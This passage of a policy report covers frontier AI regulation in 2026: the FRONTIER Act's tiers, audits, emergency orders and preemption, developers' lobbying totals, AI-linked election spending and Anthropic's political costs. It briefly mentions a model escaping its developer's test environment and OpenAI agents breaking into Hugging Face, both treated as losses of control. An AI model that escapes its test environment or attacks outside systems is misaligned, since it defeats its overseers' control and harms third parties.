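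A few states can set a standard this way because a developer is unlikely to build a different model for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California, New York and Illinois have already created a de facto national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) compares this to the EU's data protection law, which many global companies chose to follow everywhere. But the matching laws cover only frontier safety. States enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025 alone, so most of the patchwork OpenAI used to complain about remains.

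OpenAI has changed its method more than its goal. It used its 2024 letter to Wiener and its 2025 submission to the White House and letter to Newsom to try to avoid separate state requirements. By 2026 Congress had rejected the moratorium and California's law was in force, so encouraging states to copy one another had become a more realistic way to get uniform rules. Schweikert reported that Illinois legislators were pursuing a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists".

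OpenAI's support for audits is the best evidence that it also came to accept stricter rules. When it testified for SB 315, neither California nor New York required audits. If OpenAI had only wanted the mildest common standard, it could have objected that Illinois was departing from it, as Kudon did. Instead, it supported the bill and then listed audits among the provisions other states should copy.

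SB 3444 suggests that OpenAI had not completely changed its position. The bill was still pending when OpenAI testified for SB 315, and it would have removed liability for the disasters that frontier safety laws are meant to prevent. Lehane's post doesn't ask for a liability shield, but it favours preventing harm over "relying primarily on accountability afterward".

OpenAI has therefore moved from resisting state safety laws to supporting moderate ones, and its warnings about policy creep suggest that it would resist stricter ones. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, raised the same concern about SB 315, asking whether such laws would lead to stronger rules or lock in "relatively modest baseline accountability standards" as the long-term norm. A state bill that let auditors judge whether a framework is adequate would be a good test of OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions.

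## Federal bills on frontier AI in 2026

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July 2026. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer follows its safety framework, and the federal bill would also have outsiders judge whether the framework is good enough, at least for the biggest companies. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, but it would also stop states from imposing some duties of their own. A developer could therefore support the bill for its safety rules or for its limits on state law.

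### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft also covered cybersecurity, research and job training. Filed as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), so its authors split it up. The safety rules for frontier developers went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with several changes:

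| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outsiders judge whether the framework is adequate | For developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Only for the very largest developers |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State laws overridden | Any that specifically regulate model development | New duties in three subjects |
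| Expiry of the main duties and the preemption | After three years | None |

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the draft's three-year freeze on state laws. They expected the technology industry to "weaponize" the freeze in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was still criticizing a three-year provision on 1 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The July bill overrides fewer state laws, but the override has no end date.

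### Who would have to do what

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has the duties of the one below it as well as its own.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
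| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

All five developers would probably be in the top tier. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California leaves their content largely to the companies. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the bill, like SB 53, could fail to cover a dangerous model that needed less computing power.

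The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois. The licensed verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would have a harder job:

1. The verifier examines the company's unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it reports to the company and the Under Secretary on any weaknesses and how to correct them.
2. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations.
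3. The verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a redacted copy and sends the Under Secretary the verifier's opinion of its response.

The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 5% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model fails. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 1% reduces the expected loss to $20 billion, and the model passes. The bill doesn't prescribe this calculation, but its test could permit a 1% chance of an enormous disaster if the benefits were large enough. Much of the benefit might also go to the developer and its customers, while other people bore the risk.

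As in Illinois, the company would choose and pay the outside verifier that checks it. The bill discourages leniency by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The bill does not expressly fine a company for ignoring a recommendation, though later regulations might require some corrections.

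Most violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. Under SB 53, it might owe $1 million if a court treated the delay as a single violation. Both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue.

The bill would probably also have required OpenAI to report July's break-in at Hugging Face, because it counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical incident. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, referred to a model that had just escaped its developer's test environment and said such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced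 AI* (2026).

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The company could demand a hearing and get a decision within 30 days, but the courts could hear only constitutional objections until the Secretary issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by showing that the danger remained. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke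 one could face up to ten years in prison.

The power to issue these orders puts the bill at level 3 on the bindingness scale. A provisional order that stopped all sales for 45 days would cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue about $2.5 billion. An order against an open model would be less effective, because the Secretary could stop Meta from distributing the weights but could not recall copies already downloaded.

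The bill would also give developers some protection by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that feared an improvised ban might prefer this process, which has deadlines and hearings.

### What section 9(b) would override

Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Broadband Breakfast notes that states could still apply their general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own AI purchases.

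The bill doesn't define "new". If it means obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would remain enforceable. If it means anything beyond what federal law requires, parts of all three could become unenforceable. The bill bans states from enforcing such rules as well as adopting them, and its sponsors say they want a single national standard. Both points favour the second reading, but a court would have to decide.

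The second reading could also leave a gap between state and federal requirements, because the preemption has no delayed start, while the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year after the bill becomes law. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

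States would keep more power than the phrase "national standard" suggests. A state could probably still make developers liable for catastrophes, as SB 1047 would have done, and California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because neither liability nor whistleblower protection is one of the three subjects.

Supporting this preemption differs from supporting the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal duties in exchange. The FRONTIER Act is more binding than existing state laws, so support for it would count as positive on this report's scale. Section 9(b) would benefit developers by protecting them from stricter future state laws on those three subjects.

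### Reactions to the draft and the bill

OpenAI called the June draft a productive step. The statement was friendlier than its letter against SB 1047 but did not commit the company to supporting the bill that followed.

In late July, Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organisations. None was a frontier developer, though this doesn't show that the developers opposed the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed. Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, thought it much better than the June draft but said important issues remained.

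Saxena reported that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. Liccardo didn't name the developers, and a company can favour audits without accepting verifiers who judge its whole approach or a secretary who can suspend its models. His statement is too little evidence to score any of the five developers' stances on the FRONTIER Act.

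### What companies asked for after the summer's incidents

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The call followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and its August request to extend SB 53. It went further than the voluntary federal partnership OpenAI had proposed in 2025, but it created no legal obligations.

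Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could learn more than an annual auditor, but both companies could withdraw their promises without breaking a law.

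On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so it is at level 0. The signatures are weak evidence of whether the five developers want binding rules, because three of them had not publicly supported Illinois's compulsory audits and signed anyway.

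Of these proposals, only the FRONTIER Act would bind developers if Congress passed it. In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### Floor preemption as a test

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would replace section 9(b) with floor preemption. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of 29 November, she had not released the full text.

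Incident reports show how a floor would work, assuming that the states and Congress define an incident in the same way:

| State deadline | What happens under a 72-hour federal floor |
|---|---|
| 15 days, as in California | The federal deadline replaces it |
| 72 hours, as in Illinois | The company's deadline stays the same |
| 24 hours, in a hypothetical state | The stricter state deadline survives |

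Real laws would be harder to compare. A state might set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents, and someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

The change separates two reasons for wanting a federal law. Suppose a developer expects state rules to cost it $50 million a year if Congress does nothing, with $10 million coming from weak rules and $40 million from stricter rules that states may add later. The federal duties would cost it $30 million.

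| | Annual cost to the developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | $50 million | |
| Federal law that overrides all these state rules | $30 million | Saves $20 million |
| Federal law with a floor | $30 million + $40 million = $70 million | Costs $20 million more |

A developer that cared only about cost would support the July version and oppose the floor, while one that thought the federal duties were worth an extra $20 million a year would support both.

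A developer could sincerely want strong federal duties and still oppose the floor because it finds following different state rules wasteful. Such a company could offer to accept stricter federal duties in exchange for a single standard. EPIC's Alan Butler suggested something close to this on 1 December, when he said Congress should match the strongest state protections. A company that asked only to restore the preemption, without offering anything in return, would have a weaker claim to want federal safety rules.

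The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. A developer might object to those duties but not to the floor, so its reasons would matter as much as its position.

The test should be easiest for Anthropic, which lobbied to protect state laws in 2025 while saying it preferred federal ones. It is harder for OpenAI, which wants states to copy a common standard and has warned them against adding much to it. Broadband Breakfast does not report an answer from either company, or from Google, Meta or xAI. Companies also have a reasonable excuse to wait until they can read the full text. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him once Democrats take control of the House in January.

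Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, came closest to giving an answer from the industry. On 1 December he said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what mattered was a harmonized national approach, Keith reported. A floor would let states depart from such an approach, so his remark suggests that CCIA would oppose one, but he did not say so directly.

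## Lobbying and election spending

The five developers have said little in public about floor preemption, but they can also lobby Congress privately. Federal law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise, but not what they ask for. Election spending reveals more, because a group that pays for campaign advertisements has to choose a candidate.

### What the disclosures record

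Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists files a report with Congress every quarter. The report lists the company's total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, the subjects it lobbied on, the chambers and agencies it contacted, and its lobbyists' names. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists $890,000 in spending and four lobbyists. It describes the subjects in brief terms, such as artificial intelligence, copyright and cybersecurity, and names no bill.

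Anthropic's April 2026 filing, in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), is more detailed. It lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, which concerns chip exports, and a bill on children's safety online. But the entry most likely to cover binding safety laws is only "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". A company could have used those words whether it wanted Congress to override state laws or wanted to protect them. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also notes that a listed subject doesn't show which side a company took.

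The federal reports also leave out most lobbying of state governments, so they show little of what companies spent on SB 1047, SB 53 or SB 315. Trade associations file separately and don't break down their spending by member. In the second quarter of 2026, TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying and NetChoice spent $60,000, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One is a nonprofit that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics.

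Even the totals are not fully comparable. A company can report its spending using the lobbying law's definition of lobbying or one of two tax-code definitions, which can also include some state lobbying and appeals to the public. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic used the lobbying law's definition in the third quarter, while Nvidia used one from the tax code.

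### Totals from 2023 to 2026

The figures below come from the filings or from totals that journalists and watchdogs took from them. "One quarter" means July to September in 2023 and April to June in 2026. A dash marks a period left out of the comparison.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.21M | about $0.7M | $3.1M | $3.53M | $2.11M |
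| OpenAI | $0.26M | $1.76M | $2.99M | $2.22M | $1.53M |
| Google | $3.0M in one quarter | about $14.8M | $16.6M | $5.3M in one quarter | — |
| Meta | $5.1M in one quarter | about $24.3M | $26.3M | about $13.1M | — |
| Microsoft | $2.3M in one quarter | about $10.3M | $10.1M | about $3M in one quarter | at least $2M |
| X (part of xAI) | $0.16M in one quarter | $0.72M | $0.72M | $0.19M in one quarter | — |

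Most of the annual totals for 2025 are from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Anthropic's is from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The approximate figures for 2024 are calculated from the growth rates in those two sources. For 2023, Anthropic's total is from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and the single-quarter figures are from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

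Google's totals are the least certain. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $13.1 million in 2025, $3.5 million less than Issue One's figure. The two counts may include different Alphabet companies. X's filings are only a partial guide to xAI's lobbying, since SpaceX can lobby for xAI too.

Published figures for OpenAI's lobbying spending in the first half of 2025 also disagree. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), citing the Financial Times, gave $1.8 million, and the Brennan Center (2025) gave more than $1.7 million. OpenAI's own filings total $1.18 million ($560,000 in the first quarter and $620,000 in the second), according to Ithildin, an unofficial compilation of public records. Issue One's total for the year supports the lower figure. Subtracting the $920,000 and $890,000 that Axios' *Meta outspends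 Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported for the third and fourth quarters also leaves $1.18 million.

The higher figures probably add fees that outside lobbying firms reported for their work for OpenAI. Ithildin puts those fees at $1.94 million from 2023 to 2025. But a company is supposed to include such fees in its own report, so adding them counts some of the money twice. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had nearly doubled its half-year spending to $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). That fits a starting point of $1.18 million but not one of $1.8 million. (PYMNTS gives the earlier year as 2022, but OpenAI had no federal lobbyists then.)

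### Company size and direction

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown faster than OpenAI's. It rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic outspent OpenAI in each of the first three quarters of 2026.

At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would outspend OpenAI on lobbying even relative to company size. Infobae reports that Anthropic is seeking a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion and OpenAI one of up to $1.4 trillion. Anthropic would spend about $8.4 million a year, or roughly $5.60 for every $1 million of valuation, and OpenAI about $6.1 million, or roughly $4.40.

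Meta spent about three times as much on lobbying as Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, but its $6 million was only about 0.01% of one quarter's advertising revenue. Much of Meta's lobbying also has little to do with AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists content moderation, digital taxes and privacy among the subjects the largest technology companies lobby on.

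These totals don't show whether a company wanted stricter or looser rules. A company that spends $2 million lobbying for compulsory audits reports the same total as one that spends $2 million lobbying against them. A company can also pursue several aims at once. Besides AI legislation, Anthropic's April filing covers export controls, energy for data centres and military procurement. Its record spending could reflect any of these other subjects, none of which would directly restrict how it develops its models. OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight in the third quarter, but it could have been seeking either more oversight or less.

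Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation. The lobbying totals can't support that claim, and Anthropic's political donations contradict it.

### Who pays for the election groups

The two largest political networks concerned with AI use both super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. A super PAC has to disclose its donors and what it spends for or against candidates, while a 501(c)(4) can campaign on policy without naming its donors.

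Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a national framework for AI instead of separate state rules. It has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue ads. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the network said it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee told the Federal Election Commission it had received only $50.3 million in direct donations.

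Its opponent is Public First. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the group to support candidates who want to regulate AI. The group's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
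|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Personal | Public First's super PAC | $1 million |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists | Personal | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each in 2025 |

OpenAI is not among Leading the Future's named donors. Brockman is OpenAI's president, but his gift does not commit the company, and the network's aims differ from OpenAI's later support for state safety laws. His gift is still worth noting beside OpenAI's scores because few people have more influence over the company. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* put his commitment at $50 million. He later backed out of the second $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, according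 to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Anthropic donated $20 million of company money in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, together about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) said that the recipient, Public First Action, would oppose preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. When it announced the second, Anthropic (2026) argued that transparency was no longer enough and that governments needed a way to slow or block the release of dangerous models. That would be a level 3 rule. Like Altman's licensing proposal in 2023, it was easy to recommend, but Anthropic also paid a group to campaign for AI regulation.

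Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first donation as money to back candidates. Anthropic later said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate. This restriction matters less than it seems, because a donation for one purpose can free money for another. For example, a group with $30 million of unrestricted money might plan to spend $20 million of it on public education. If a donor gives it $20 million for education alone, the group can spend its own $20 million on elections without breaking the donor's condition.

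Anthropic's share of Public First Action's funding would have been at most 40% after its second donation, although Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) says that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic. The group had already passed $80 million before that donation, which would have brought its total to at least $100 million.

Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* put Anthropic employees' personal donations at $2.15 million in one quarter, on top of Amodei's. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, found that some outlets reported $1.26 million and others $2.2 million.

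Meta also set up a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of its aims is to counter state regulation of AI. Meta and Anthropic, as companies, have therefore created or funded opposing political groups.

Elon Musk spent over $445 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit, far more than either AI network. But he was supporting Republicans in general, so his spending is poor evidence of what he or xAI wants from AI laws.

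### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for an open congressional seat covering part of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's 23 June primary was very likely to win in November.

Leading the Future made Bores its first major target. In its opening television advertisement, in December 2025, the group said that he would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats" to regulate AI, which would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, were backing him. Popular Information found this inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people in effective altruism, a movement Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest, but that is a much weaker connection.

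After groups with ties to Anthropic began spending in support of Bores, Leading the Future portrayed him as Anthropic's candidate. His rivals repeated the argument, including Jack Schlossberg, who told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the dispute was about whether to regulate powerful companies. Newsday (2026) reported that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million for Bores. Larsen said he was responding to threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation.

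AINauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives the final sums on each side of the AI dispute:

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| For Bores, by groups favouring AI safety rules | $19.26 million |
| Against Bores, by Leading the Future's network | $8.15 million |
| For his rival Micah Lasher, by a super PAC with money from Michael Bloomberg | about $10 million |

The third sum comes from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Spending by the AI groups alone favored Bores by more than two to one. With the Bloomberg money included, the two sides were almost even, at $19.26 million to about $18.15 million. Public First paid for $15 million of the support for Bores, according to NDTV Profit.

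Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35.0%. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly and supported a pause on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you". Before the vote, Carson had said that he wanted Bores to win but that "we win either way", as Lasher was also very good on AI.

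Leading the Future therefore helped to defeat the candidate it opposed, but the seat went to another supporter of the same law. It is also unclear how much its money contributed, since Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that observers had expected Lasher to win. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks helped Bores, because he was polling in single digits before they began. Bores's vote share did rise a great deal, but he also gained from $19 million in favourable spending, so the attacks are only one possible explanation.

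The campaign might still have served Leading the Future's purpose by frightening other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal that legislators who push for regulation without the industry's input can expect to become targets. Public First's spending signaled that they can expect help. A state senator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could have learned from this race that it would attract $8 million in attacks, or $19 million in support.

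### The November 2026 midterms

Both networks claimed success in the midterm elections on 3 November. NDTV Profit's totals were:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | over $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Public First supplied its own spending figure, and two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time of the count.

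Leading the Future's higher success rate does not show that it had more influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight each had a 37.5% chance. Even if its money had no effect, it could expect 38 winners in the first group and three in the second, which adds up to the 41 it actually had.

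Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive seats lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays a report by WIRED. The costliest defeat was that of Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. Leading the Future's Republican affiliate and a closely linked super PAC had together spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Two other Republicans, in Montana and North Carolina, lost after the affiliate spent over $500,000 on their campaigns.

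The winning candidates Public First supported included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. It also supported several Republicans who lost. In March it had spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, survive a primary challenge (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). That money probably mattered more than most of the spending in November, because her primary was close.

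The national swing to the Democrats makes all these results harder to interpret. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A Republican could have lost because of that swing regardless of what Leading the Future spent, and a Democrat backed by Public First could have won without its help. Both networks had focused mainly on the primaries. HR NEWS, citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

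Voters' views on AI are clearer than the effect of the money. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the second question combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike because of their electricity and water use, so some of the 56% may have no opinion on audits of safety frameworks. An earlier survey of more than 6,000 people, in June, ranked AI 29th among 39 issues.

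The results show that candidates could support strict AI laws and still win against a well-funded opponent, but not that their support gained them votes.

Neither network can count on the candidates it helped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries in the House races, called for federal guardrails.

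Leading the Future could still gain more from backing safe candidates than their easy victories suggest. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats, with 56 seats, would need at least four Republicans to pass a strict law over determined opposition, while Leading the Future would need only 41 senators to block one. But its goal of a national law that overrides state rules also needs 60 votes.

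## Political costs to developers that back regulation

In 2025 Anthropic was the only one of the five developers to endorse a state safety law before it passed. Officials in the Trump administration resented its support for regulation, but they also had other grievances against the company. By late 2026 Anthropic had lost its Pentagon business and had been required on one occasion to take its two newest models offline. K in the costly-signal formula is the immediate political harm of endorsing a bill, so it should include only the losses that Anthropic's support for regulation helped cause.

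### Anger over the moratorium

The first documented cost dates from May 2025, when Anthropic was lobbying Congress against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Albergotti reported that White House staff working on AI policy had come to see the company as an obstacle. They also complained that it had hired former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. One of its advisers, Ben Buchanan, opposed a deal to send American AI chips to Gulf states. Amodei had also annoyed them by predicting that AI would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

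The hiring complaint seems to have been serious on its own. The Information reported that the Biden hires had aggravated Trump officials, and that Anthropic later dropped plans to hire a Republican and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. Lobbying against the moratorium was therefore one of at least four grievances.

The anger did not immediately cost Anthropic any known federal business. In July the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

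### Sacks's accusation

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). This complaint was mainly about regulation, unlike those made in May.

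Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had disagreed with the administration over a single provision, the moratorium, and had supported SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller firms.

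Amodei overstated SB 53's exemption for smaller companies when he wrote that the law applied only to the very largest ones. Smaller frontier developers have some duties too. His main point still holds, because few startups train models above the law's computing threshold.

Sacks exaggerated more. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI and Google could comply with that law about as easily as Anthropic. xAI had more to change, which gives the accusation some basis, but hiring a few more people would not drive a company of its size out of the market. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

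In early 2026, 1789 Capital, a venture firm where one of Trump's sons is a partner, considered investing a nine-figure sum in Anthropic but declined. Mint's *'Woke' AI spat escalates between Pentagon and Anthropic* reported that the firm's concerns included Anthropic's lobbying for AI regulation, its leaders' criticism of Trump and the former Biden officials at the company. The investment would have been between 0.3% and 3.3% of the $30 billion that Anthropic was raising, and Anthropic raised the full amount from other investors, including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund.

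### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's largest known loss began with a contract dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed in principle to the Pentagon's terms, according to Mint.

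Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to comply with his demands. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products the next day, before the deadline passed. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that the ban could cost it billions in revenue.

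Two federal courts have since reached different results under different statutes. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI use. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by 2 votes to 1. The majority wrote that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals ruling does not stop other agencies from using it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

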